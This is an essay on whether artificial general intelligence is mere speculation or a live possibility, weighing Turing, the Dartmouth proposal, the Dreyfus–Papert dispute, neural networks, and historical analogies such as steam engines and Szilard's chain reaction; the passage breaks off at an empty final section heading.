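# Is artificial general intelligence mere speculation or a live possibility?

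## What the claim says and what would make it more than speculation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do about the full range of cognitive tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. The British mathematician Alan Turing argued in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that a digital computer might one day converse about as well as a person. Five years later, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues gave the field its name and a research plan in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955). The phrase "artificial general intelligence" came into use much later. According to the science journalist George Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a small group of researchers rallied around the term during AI's slump in the 1990s, before business leaders took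 it over.

People have long disputed whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a real prospect. Some critics call it speculation because nobody knows what intelligence is or how brains produce it. Their opponents answer that brains are physical systems, that evolution produced intelligence without a theory of it, and that learning machines keep passing tests that people expected them to fail. In much of this dispute, people are arguing about different claims, because "AGI is possible" can mean several things.

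### Four claims under one name

AGI is *possible in principle* if neither logic nor the laws of physics rule it out. It is *practically feasible* if people could build it with knowledge, data, time and computing power they could obtain. A more specific claim is that *present methods*, chiefly training large neural networks, will produce it. Most of the attention goes to the claim that it will come *soon*.

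A person can accept any of these without accepting anything further. In principle, a machine could find a perfect strategy for chess by working through every line of play to the end. But the usual estimate of the number of possible games is around 10^120, so no computer will ever finish that search. Someone may likewise think that AGI is physically possible but would take too much computation to achieve.

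Others think AGI is feasible but doubt that today's training methods are the right way to get it. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet. It would be more compact than a human being, would have read far less, and would learn and reason better.

Someone can accept a method and still deny that success is near, as Turing did. He thought that digital computers of the kind already running would be adequate, given more storage and the right program, and that they probably did not need to be faster. But he expected success to take about fifty years.

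If AGI will come soon, then it is feasible, and if it is feasible, then it is possible in principle, but the reverse does not follow. "Soon" does not even imply "by present methods", since somebody might find a new method next year. So a missed date does not refute feasibility, and an argument from physics does not support a date. Enthusiasts overlook this when they defend a forecast by pointing out that the brain is made of atoms, as do sceptics who discredit a forecast and assume they have also answered the argument from physics.

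### How much the machine must do

People also disagree about what "general" means. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people do, whereas Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind defines it as a system with all the cognitive capacities that people have.

A sceptic who denies that AGI in OpenAI's sense can exist must hold that machines will keep falling short across a large part of paid work. A single human ability that machines never match would rule out AGI in Hassabis's sense but not in OpenAI's, because the word "most" in OpenAI's definition allows exceptions. If no machine could ever devise a physical theory as original as general relativity, for example, AGI in Hassabis's sense would not exist, even if machines did nine tenths of the world's office work. But OpenAI's definition covers whatever work the economy pays for. If that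 includes plumbing and nursing, doubts about robots are a reason to doubt AGI in OpenAI's sense, though not AGI defined in purely cognitive terms.

A third definition does not require human-level ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, in conversation with Musser, treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig concluded in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, since the models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. A sceptic who accepts this definition has to dispute that the abilities of existing machines are open-ended. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, uses a stricter standard. He finds that OpenAI's latest model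 does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

Definitions of AGI differ so much that in September 2026 one company could suggest it had arrived or was imminent while veterans of the field disagreed. The definition "about the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do" is closest to Hassabis's, except that "about" allows a few gaps.

### The charge of speculation

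Critics who call AGI speculation usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Nobody has a theory of what intelligence is or how brains produce it.
2. Nobody can responsibly predict a thing for which there is no theory.
3. So the claim that AGI is possible, or on its way, is idle.

The argument is strongest against predictions of when artificial general intelligence will arrive. It is weaker against the claim that such a system is possible in principle, because that claim is not a prediction. Its force against the claim that such a system is feasible depends on whether people can build things they do not yet understand.

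A claim is *mere speculation* if no available argument or evidence gives a reason to raise or lower its probability. It is a *live possibility* if, on present evidence, it is too probable to leave out of inquiry and planning, even though it may be false. Some claims are neither. For example, the claim that perpetual motion is possible is neither speculative nor live, because physics gives excellent reasons to think it false.

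The word "live" comes from the American philosopher William James's 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe*. James called a hypothesis live if it appeals as a real possibility to the person considering it, and he measured its liveness by that person's willingness to act. A chemist who finds a hypothesis live enough will spend a year testing it. Liveness in this sense depends on the particular thinker, and James said that fear, hope, prejudice and the prestige of an opinion all help to produce it. By his measure AGI is live for people who invest billions in it, but their willingness to invest is only weak evidence that it can be built.

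Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, offered a standard that looks less personal. In *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, Levi (1999) counts a hypothesis as a serious possibility if what the inquirer already regards as settled does not rule it out. Even an outcome with probability zero can pass this test. Levi's example is a game in which somebody tosses a coin until it first lands heads. The probability that the game will end is 1, and yet it might not end. AGI passes the test for anyone who has not already settled that machines cannot have minds, but that is far too little to justify planning for it. A live possibility must also be probable enough to matter.

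Still, one of Levi's demands is worth keeping. *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* (Olsson, 2006) explains that Levi wanted each person to apply a single standard of serious possibility to both theoretical inquiry and practical decisions. An official who calls AGI impossible in a seminar but budgets for it at work breaks that rule.

### How evidence moves a probability

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation should raise or lower the probability of a hypothesis. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds on the hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds. To take invented numbers, suppose a reader gives AGI's feasibility a probability of 20 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 4, and a learning system then passes a difficult test. If the reader thinks this had a 60 per cent chance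 of happening if AGI is feasible and a 20 per cent chance if it is not, the likelihood ratio is 3, the odds become 3 to 4, and the probability rises to about 43 per cent. If the two chances were 60 and 50 per cent, the ratio would be 1.2 and the probability would rise only to about 23 per cent. An observation with a ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged, however impressive it looks, so a claim is mere speculation if every available argument and observation has a ratio of about 1.

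A critic may object that the starting figure of 20 per cent came from nowhere, and that ignorance about intelligence means having no number at all. The objection is fair, but a person can learn from evidence without starting from an exact probability. Levi (2007), in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, rejects the demand that a rational person must hold one exact probability and allows a whole set of them. If someone's range for AGI runs from 5 to 30 per cent, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 shifts it to roughly 14 to 56 per cent. Only a range that covers everything between 0 and 1 stays the same, because each probability in it moves to another already in the range. The charge of speculation requires ignorance that complete, which would also leave no grounds for saying that AGI will never happen.

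### Who owes a proof

The same ignorance weakens a confident denial, because if nobody knows what intelligence is, nobody knows that machines lack the means to produce it. Olsson retells an example from Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of American pragmatism. The French philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people would never know the chemical composition of the fixed stars, but the spectroscope, which reveals it from starlight, came soon afterwards. One bad denial does not discredit all denials, but it does show that not seeing how something could be done is a poor reason to conclude that it never will be.

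Turing attributed such denials to people's experience with machines. They have seen thousands, each built for a narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and conclude that all machines must be like this. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He also warned against treating a failure to find the laws of human behaviour as a sign that there are none. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he challenged anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones. The program followed exact rules, but watching it would not reveal them. This weakens one argument against thinking machines but gives no positive reason to believe in them.

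Critics of AGI share the burden of proof with those who predict when it will arrive. The critics tend to rely, knowingly or not, on a rule of the English mathematician W. K. Clifford, which James quotes to resist it: it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. But "AGI will never exist" is also a belief and falls under the same rule, while calling AGI a live possibility does not require believing that it will arrive. Anyone who announces a date needs evidence for it, and anyone who says "never" needs an argument that machines cannot have general intelligence or that people cannot build machines that do. Calling AGI "mere speculation" also needs support, because it is a verdict on every argument and observation on offer. A critic who says this has to go through them and show that they carry no weight, which takes more than pointing to the missing theory.

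James held that where a choice is forced, living and momentous, and evidence cannot settle it, suspending judgment is itself a decision and carries the same risk of missing the truth. Beliefs about AGI are seldom forced in this way, but the decision whether to prepare for it is, because a government that delays deciding is not preparing in the meantime.

### What a computer can compute

The founding arguments for AGI rest on the Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1930s mathematical model of a device that follows a finite set of rules step by step. The machine has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Each rule covers one combination of state and symbol, and fixes what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. For example, to add 1 to a binary number, the machine starts at the rightmost digit.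 If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left; if it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011, it produces 1100. Turing also showed that a single *universal* machine can imitate any other Turing machine whose rules are written on its tape. An ordinary computer is a universal machine, apart from its limited memory.

The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person could work out by following a fixed procedure with unlimited paper and time. Nobody can prove this, because "fixed procedure" is an informal notion. Mathematicians accept it largely because several quite different attempts to define the notion produced exactly the same set of functions. Because the thesis is only about following rules, it does not imply that a brain follows rules of this kind or that a computer can reproduce every physical process. Those claims need separate arguments.

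### Two conjectures

In his 1950 paper, Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a test. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He conceded that a machine could think in a way very different from ours and fail the game for that reason. But he said this objection would not matter if a machine played well.

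Turing asked whether there are *imaginable* digital computers that would do well in the imitation game, rather than whether existing ones would. Because digital computers are universal, the question is whether one computer with enough storage and speed and a suitable program could play the game. His claim was that this is possible in principle. He also predicted that in about fifty years, programs would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The century ended without such a program, which counts against his date but hardly weakens his claim about imaginable computers.

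Turing admitted to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views, and he described two of his own analogies as "recitations tending to produce belief". He defended the right to conjecture, arguing that scientists do not simply move from one established fact to the next, and that conjectures suggest useful lines of research and do no harm as long as they are kept apart from proved facts. This seems right as a defence of doing the research, but it does not make the conjecture any more probable, so a critic can accept all of it and still ask for evidence.

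The Dartmouth proposal also acknowledged that its claim was unproven. McCarthy and colleagues asked for ten men to spend two months in the summer of 1956 working "on the basis of the conjecture" that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. This conjecture combines two ideas. The first is that a computer can carry out any sufficiently precise description, which universality makes hard to deny. The second is that intelligence can be described that precisely, and for this the proposal offered hope and a list of topics. They thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write the programs, more than a lack of machine capacity, and that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of the problems in one summer.

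### Machines that learn

Turing had already estimated how long it would take to write such a program by hand. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need fifty years, provided they discarded none of their work. He suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind instead and then educating it, and he expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the program.

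Modern neural networks learn in roughly this way. A network consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal. The weights start out more or less random. During training, the network receives an example, and a program compares its output with the right answer and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. For example, with a single weight of 0.5, an input of 2 and a right answer of 3, the output is 1 and the squared error is 4. Calculus shows that a larger weight would reduce the error, and a small step might take the weight to 0.9, which gives an output of 1.8 and a squared error of 1.44. A large network repeats this over billions of weights and enormous numbers of examples. Its builders then test it on new examples, because a network that had merely memorized the training examples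 would fail on those.

This changes what the Dartmouth conjecture requires. A trained network is itself a completely precise description, since every weight is written down, and a computer can run it. The people who trained it may understand very little of it. So the lack of a theory of intelligence does not by itself prevent people from producing a program that does some of what intelligence does. Universality does not settle whether training can produce one that does nearly all of it.

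## Dreyfus's comparison of AI with alchemy

In the decade after the Dartmouth meeting, many leading AI researchers wrote rules by hand instead of training networks. Their programs represented a problem in symbols and worked on it step by step. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that this work had stalled for reasons that better programming would not remove. He wrote the paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. He asked whether a digital computer could do simple things that children do, such as playing games, reading sentences and recognizing patterns. He set aside whether a robot could fall in love or be conscious.

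### Early success and what followed it

The main difficulty for these programs was the number of possibilities. A chess player has about thirty legal moves in a typical position, so a program that examines every line must check 27,000 lines to look three moves ahead and 729 million to look six ahead. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, the researchers Dreyfus criticized most, used *heuristics*, rules of thumb for discarding unpromising lines. In 1957 their Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems taken from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. Their later General Problem Solver compared the current state of a puzzle with the goal and chose an operation that would reduce the difference.

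Then progress slowed. Dreyfus reported that their chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960 and had not improved since, although Simon had predicted that a computer would be world champion by 1967. The logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without any heuristics, which gave little support to the idea that heuristics were the secret of reasoning. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years. Anthony Oettinger, who had produced the first mechanical dictionary in 1954, now called the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation "grim".

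In each field, Dreyfus saw quick success with an easy task, then confident forecasts, then unexpected trouble. This pattern reminded him of the alchemists, who distilled mercury from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. He also compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and claims to be making progress towards the moon.

This pattern is weak evidence, because fields that eventually succeed also run into trouble after their first results. The comparison is also less dismissive of AI's goal than the paper's title suggests. People did eventually make gold from lead, as Dreyfus pointed out, but only after they had given up alchemy for chemistry and then nuclear physics. He accused AI researchers of working at the wrong level, on a goal that another approach might reach.

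### What the programs left out

Dreyfus looked at what people do at the points where the programs got stuck and described three abilities he thought the programs lacked.

*Fringe consciousness* is the use of information without attending to it. Dreyfus quoted a chess player thinking aloud, who first noticed that an opposing rook was undefended and then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus called the first step "zeroing in" and the second "counting out". Newell, Shaw and Simon thought that a person considers far fewer than 100 positions per move, so the player can hardly have found the rook by checking everything consciously. They could reply that he checked unconsciously, but Dreyfus asked why, if his unconscious search was so fast and accurate, he switched to a slow conscious one as soon as he had found the rook. Dreyfus thought that cues from all over the board had made one part of it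 look promising.

People can also tell the *essential from the accidental*. Newell, Shaw and Simon's planning program for logic exercises first solved a simplified version of each problem, ignoring details such as the order of the symbols. To do this, it relied on the researchers' own division of the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. They had made this division before they began programming, and Dreyfus thought it was the part of the task that needed insight.

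Dreyfus illustrated *tolerance of ambiguity* with an example from the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. A boy looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because they know how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work this out, and that it was hopeless to try giving a computer a universal encyclopedia. Dreyfus added that people make a meaning only as exact as the occasion requires. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, who might stand a mile away.

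He thought recognizing complex patterns takes all three abilities. A person can recognize an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne by its likeness to a typical Cézanne, even if no list of features covers every one.

### Three ways for a program to get stuck

A defender of the programs could accept all this and still hope to get the same results by other means. Dreyfus admitted that he could not set a limit on how closely clever heuristics might approximate human performance. His stronger argument was that programs of this kind need all the relevant information in explicit form, and he gave three reasons why everyday life does not supply it in that form.

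Betting on horses illustrates the *infinity of facts*. A program can consider a horse's age, jockey and past results, but the race may depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. The program could never finish examining every fact that might matter, but if it leaves some out, it will sometimes miss the one that decides the race.

The *indeterminacy of needs* makes it hard even to say what counts as relevant. Relevance depends on a person's goals and needs, and people often discover what they need only when something satisfies that need. So a programmer cannot always fix the goal in advance. A second program could select what is essential for the first, but it would require its own standard of what is essential, and the same problem would recur without end.

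The *reciprocity of context* leads to a circle, because the meaning of a word depends on its context, and the context consists of other words whose meanings are just as unsettled. A program that has to settle every word before it can settle any cannot begin. Dreyfus found the same circle in chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends on such things as the chance of a forced mate, and judging that chance involves judging which pieces are in danger.

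From all this he derived a forecast for four areas of intelligent activity.

| Area | Examples | Prospect for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic: meaning and context play no part | Learning nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Good |
| Simple formal: explicit rules and manageable calculation | Noughts and crosses, checkers, some logical proofs | Good |
| Complex formal: explicit rules but too many possibilities | Chess, go, harder mathematics | Slight |
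| Non-formal: meaning and context matter, and nobody has spelled them out | Natural language, riddles, recognizing varied or distorted patterns | None |

If this division is right, success with logic proofs is very weak evidence that machines will be able to hold a conversation. Researchers had assumed that these tasks differed only in difficulty, so that success at any one was progress towards the rest.

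### What Dreyfus denied

Dreyfus concluded that significant progress in the two harder areas must await computers "of an entirely different sort", whose only existing prototype was the human brain. He was more explicit in a 1967 passage that Seymour Papert, a mathematician in MIT's AI group, quoted against him in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). In that passage, Dreyfus accepted that some kind of computer could behave intelligently, since the brain plainly does, and limited his claim to digital computers. So he accepted that AGI is possible in principle, but his objection went beyond hand-written rules. He ruled out, for practical purposes, the kind of machine that AI researchers used then and still use today.

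Dreyfus's own concessions make that hard to defend. He agreed that the brain obeys the laws of physics and chemistry, and that a digital computer with enough memory and time could solve the equations describing it. He thought this was useless in practice, because nobody knew the equations and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long. He also insisted, correctly, that solving them would not show that the brain itself works in discrete steps, since a chemical solution settles into equilibrium without calculating anything.

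But if a digital computer could in principle reproduce a brain, it could in principle interpret the sentence about the box and the pen, even though each of its steps is explicit. So the infinity of facts and the other two problems are limits on programs that try to represent the situation itself as a list of explicit facts and rules, not on digital computers as such.

The remaining evidence, the record of failure, is poor evidence about what digital computers can do. Someone who thinks that they can never handle language would have expected the translation projects to stall, but so would someone who thinks that they can, though not with hand-written rules. The likelihood ratio between the two views is therefore close to 1. A method's failure is evidence against the machine only if there is reason to think that the method is nearly the best the machine can use. There was little reason to think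 so in 1965, when computers were tiny and the field was about ten years old.

### Papert's reply and a game of chess

Papert's main complaint, in a long and angry memo, was that whenever one procedure failed, Dreyfus concluded that no procedure could succeed. For example, Dreyfus said that a computer could not search an enormous list of facts in time, as if it had to read the list item by item. Nobody reads a whole telephone directory to find a number, because the names are in alphabetical order.

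Papert answered the argument about the circle of context with a pair of equations, *x* + *y* = 101 and *x* − *y* = 99. Neither unknown can be fixed without the other, yet the equations have a solution, *x* = 100 and *y* = 1. Programmers also routinely define things in terms of themselves. The factorial of a number *n* is *n* times the factorial of *n* − 1, and the factorial of 0 is 1, so the calculation always ends. A programmer could define danger in chess in a similar way. These examples show that mutual dependence need not be a vicious circle, but not how to write the equations for a paragraph of English. Papert agreed that ambiguity was a serious practical problem.

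Papert replied to the horse race example that people overlook things too. Dreyfus was comparing a machine that sometimes misses the decisive fact with a person who never misses anything. This is a fair answer to the claim that a machine must sometimes fail. It is harder to explain why people so often notice the right thing without checking everything else. Papert's answer was that they have the appropriate knowledge, but that leaves open how they find it when they need it.

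Papert also checked some of Dreyfus's arithmetic. Dreyfus had counted checkers as an easy game partly because a program could explore every possibility up to twenty moves ahead. Even with only five legal moves per position, that search would cover about 95 trillion lines of play and take three years at a millionth of a second per line. No checkers program was doing this, so the boundary between Dreyfus's simple and complex games was a matter of degree.

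The best-known episode of the dispute came in 1967, when Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. An AI newsletter printed the game, and its only comment was Dreyfus's own remark that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". He protested that the remark was a statement of fact about the programs of the time, not a prediction.

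This is a reasonable reading of that one sentence. But Dreyfus also wrote in the paper that the boundary of what computers could achieve might be near, and that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion". Papert saw that this left him with a dilemma. Either Mac Hack was a significant advance, and Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary had failed, or it was not, and a "near" boundary could lie beyond the ability of most human players.

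Papert proposed asking why a machine can't do a given task. The task may be beyond any finite machine, or it may be out of reach because nobody has the necessary theory, the work costs too much, or too few talented people are available. He thought Dreyfus had mistaken shortages of money and people for a limit on machines, since the experiments Dreyfus cited involved less programming than a new computer language does.

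### Skills that nobody wrote down

Dreyfus forecast the future of hand-written rules more accurately than most of the experts he criticized. Programs that relied on dictionaries and grammars translated poorly for decades, largely because of ambiguity and context, as he had said. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand, but decades of work and millions of entries did not give a computer a child's grasp of everyday situations.

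Dreyfus was badly wrong about digital computers. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, without anything like fringe consciousness, largely by counting out up to 200 million positions a second.

Neural networks eventually succeeded at language and pattern recognition with a different method. They learn from examples, so nobody has to list the features of a face or the rules for interpreting "pen". Modern translation networks represent each word as a long list of numbers and revise each list at every layer based on the surrounding words, so no word's meaning has to be settled before the others.

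Arithmetic can express this kind of doubt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "pen" means a writing implement nine times out of ten and a playpen otherwise, but that a sentence about a toy box in a pen is 50 times as likely if the pen is a playpen. The odds on a playpen then rise from 1 to 9 to 50 to 9, or about 85 per cent. A network need not do this calculation, but its numbers can represent a similar degree of doubt, which further context can raise or lower. Each number is exact even though the meaning it represents is uncertain, and Papert had already accused Dreyfus of confusing the two.

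Chess programs can now even do something like zeroing in. AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind presented in 2017, learned the game by playing against itself. Its network takes in the whole position and picks out a few promising moves, and a search then counts them out. It beat a leading conventional program while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

So learned networks confirm what Dreyfus said about rules, since they have skills that nobody managed to write down. But they run on digital computers, which refutes what he said about machines. He had considered two ways to make such a computer intelligent: spelling out the situation in facts and rules, or solving the equations of the brain's chemistry. Trained networks use neither method. They are made of simple connected units, an idea taken from the brain, but they leave out nearly all of its chemistry.

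Dreyfus did consider learning. But the most successful language-learning program he knew of merely paired nonsense syllables, and he argued that learning a real language already requires the abilities that computers lack.

Papert did not foresee this route either. He expected intelligence to come from large amounts of knowledge and well-defined operations on it, and he was right that an intelligent system would have to be large. But he dismissed as romantics the people who hoped to get intelligence from randomly connected, self-organizing machines. Modern networks start with random weights, which training then organizes.

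Like Turing's number program, a thought experiment of Papert's helps explain how Dreyfus could be right that people can't state the rules behind some skills, yet wrong about what machines can do. Onlookers watch a sealed computer sort cubes into two stacks. They might never find its exact criterion, and some might wrongly conclude that no program could do the same. People's failure to state the rule behind a skill is a good reason to doubt that they can program it by hand, but not that a program for it exists.

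### Bodies and relevance

In his 1965 paper, Dreyfus mentioned only in a footnote that intelligence might depend on having a body, and he did not defend the idea. He made it central to his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), where he argued that people rarely have to search for what is relevant, because their bodies, skills and needs already make some things in a situation stand out.

Dreyfus took up neural networks in the 1992 edition, which he retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*. By then he regarded rule-based AI as a failing research programme. He took networks more seriously, because they can learn from examples without rules, but he doubted they would generalize as people do. Any set of examples fits many different patterns, and a network may extend one that no person would choose. A learning system's built-in preference for some generalizations over others that fit the same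 data is called its *inductive bias*. Dreyfus thought the human bias comes from human bodies, needs and emotions, and that a network would have to share these to generalize as people do.

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, illustrated the problem with a story about a network that learned to spot tanks hidden among trees. It seemed to do well, but then somebody noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken in different weather from those without, and that the network had learned to recognize the weather. The story may be a legend, but networks do make this kind of mistake.

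The best case for Dreyfus today is that a language model may have inherited the results of human judgment about relevance without the ability that produced them. It learned from text whose writers had already decided what was worth mentioning. A report of a horse race, for example, includes the jockey's quarrel if it mattered and leaves out countless things that did not. If the model lacks that ability, it should do worst where nobody has written the relevant facts down, as in a workshop with its own unrecorded habits. A related difficulty concerns needs. The people who train a network choose its target, whereas a writer who is unhappy with a page may find out what was wrong only by changing it.

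Much of this can be tested. A model that reliably picked out the decisive fact in unfamiliar, undocumented situations would be doing what Dreyfus said it could not, even if it had learned from people what matters, since people also learn this from others. Repeated failure at this, despite more data and larger networks, would support him.

If AGI turns out to need a body, engineers can put a network in a robot and let it learn from what happens when it acts. That would make AGI slower and more expensive to build, because practice in the physical world takes longer than reading text. How much slower depends on the kind of body it needs. Engineers can already give a robot cameras, motors and the chance to fail at a task. Hunger, pain and a childhood would be much harder to provide, but nobody has shown that a machine needs them to do the cognitive work that people do.

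## Whether a thing can be built before it is understood: steam engines, atomic energy and evolution

The charge that AGI is mere speculation assumes that people cannot build what they do not understand. Trained networks already cast some doubt on this, since nobody can write down the rules they follow. Steam engines and atomic energy are older tests of the assumption, and evolution is a test in which the product was intelligence.

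### Engines without a theory of heat

In 1712 the English ironmonger Thomas Newcomen built an engine to pump water out of a coal mine. Steam filled a cylinder below a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and outside air pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. James Watt later saved much of the fuel by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which kept the cylinder hot. By 1824 steam engines drained mines, drove ships and made cloth. Yet that year the French engineer Carnot complained in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* that their theory was "very little understood" and that attempts to improve them still proceeded "almost by chance".

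Carnot wanted to know whether there was a limit to such improvements. He argued that an engine produces motion because heat passes from a hot body to a cold one, and that the most it can produce depends on the two temperatures, whether it uses steam, air or alcohol vapour. Later physicists expressed the limit as a formula: an engine can convert at most 1 − *T*c/*T*h of its heat into work, where *T*c and *T*h are the cold and hot temperatures measured from absolute zero. With a boiler at 100 °C (373 kelvins) and a condenser at 0 °C (273 kelvins), the limit is 27 per cent. Newcomen and Watt could not have known how far below the limit their engines ran. Carnot himself wrongly treated heat as an indestructible fluid, and Norton (2022), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, argues that Carnot's central notion, the reversible process, contradicts itself.

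So people built and improved engines for over a century before anyone had the theory. They had some knowledge to start from, because experiments in the 1600s had shown that air pressure could drive a piston into a vacuum. They could also see at once whether an engine raised water from the mine, and the owner could weigh the coal it burned. Trial and error suits problems like this, where failure is obvious and trying again is practical. AI developers have a similar advantage with chess or translation, but it is harder to tell whether a machine has become more general.

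### What Szilard knew in 1933

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that hopes of getting power from atoms were "moonshine". According to *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a brief cable in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, he thought experiments had disproved those hopes. In a fuller version of his words, he limited his claim to the means and knowledge of the time.

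He had good reasons. At the time, physicists split nuclei by firing protons or alpha particles at them. As Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains, nuclei repel these projectiles because both are positively charged, and only about one shot in a million hit a nucleus. Albert Einstein compared the method to shooting in the dark at scarce birds. Splitting a lithium nucleus with a proton releases about 17 million electronvolts. If accelerating each proton takes half a million electronvolts and only one proton in a million hits, the method uses roughly 30,000 times more energy than the split releases.

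The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in London and, by his own account, thought of a way round the problem on 12 September, though historians dispute the exact timing. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If an element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, those two could produce four, and those four could produce eight. After eighty doublings there would be about 10^24 neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium, and the reaction would not need any accelerated particles after the start.

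Szilard applied for a patent in 1934. He knew that neutrons enter nuclei easily, that nuclei contain enormous energy and that a doubling process grows very fast. But he did not know that a nucleus could break in two, or which element would work, if any. His most detailed scheme passed neutrons back and forth between carbon and beryllium. It required a particle made of two neutrons, which nobody had observed, and each reaction led to only one more, so the number of reactions would not have grown. He also suggested that beryllium might turn one neutron into two, but that reaction consumes energy. An early draft mentioned uranium and thorium, because they are radioactive, but he removed the passage. The application nevertheless described how to draw off the heat and use it to drive a turbine.

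A physicist could reasonably have dismissed all this in 1934. Szilard himself had almost given up by December 1938, when he wrote to the British Admiralty to suggest withdrawing the secret patent it held. That month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nuclei had split. Other physicists soon showed that each split releases spare neutrons.

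On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor. Adams (2013), in *Anniversary*, remarks that Szilard's concept worked the first time anyone tried it. This makes the original idea sound more complete than it was, because the Chicago experiment used a fuel that Szilard had lacked, and Fermi had planned the experiment in detail. Wattenberg (1993), in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*, stresses that Fermi decided on all the cautious steps and measurements.

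In 1933 Szilard realized that a chain reaction would make atomic power feasible if a suitable element existed. His idea showed that Rutherford's difficulty applied to charged projectiles and not to every method, and it gave experimenters something definite to look for. But building a reactor depended on a fact about uranium that nobody could have deduced from the idea of a chain reaction. Fermi's team understood the reactor fairly well by the time they built it, so atomic energy is a better example of how quickly people can acquire missing knowledge than of building without understanding.

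Applying the story of atomic energy to AGI requires a judgment about how far the field has got, and the analogy fits two opposing views equally well. Some people think trained networks need only more data and computing power, which would mean the field has already found its equivalent of uranium. Others think an essential idea is missing, which would put AGI where atomic energy was in 1934, with a turbine on paper but no fuel.

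### Cases that favour the sceptic

The alchemists failed to make gold because their furnaces and acids only rearranged the outer electrons of atoms, which takes a few electronvolts per atom. Turning one element into another means changing the nucleus, which typically involves millions of electronvolts. No improvement in their technique could have reached those energies, and without a theory of matter they had no way of knowing this.

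In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature in a flask of heavy water. They based the claim on measuring more heat than they could explain. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the experiment failed. Ordinary fusion of heavy hydrogen would also have produced nearly a trillion neutrons a second for every watt of heat, enough to kill anyone who stayed in the room, but Fleischmann and Pons were unharmed.

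These episodes show what can go wrong when people work without a good theory. They may persist with hopeless methods, or think they have succeeded when they haven't. But neither episode shows that people without a theory are bound to fail.

Fusion power is a more awkward case for those who believe in AGI, because people have both a theory and a working example, the Sun, but still no fusion power station. Physicists have known since the late 1930s how the Sun fuses hydrogen, and they set off a hydrogen bomb in 1952. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California obtained 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. The Sun holds its fuel together by the gravity of its enormous mass, which engineers cannot copy. Human intelligence, the working example for AGI, may likewise have depended on resources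 engineers do not have.

### Choosing analogies after the outcome

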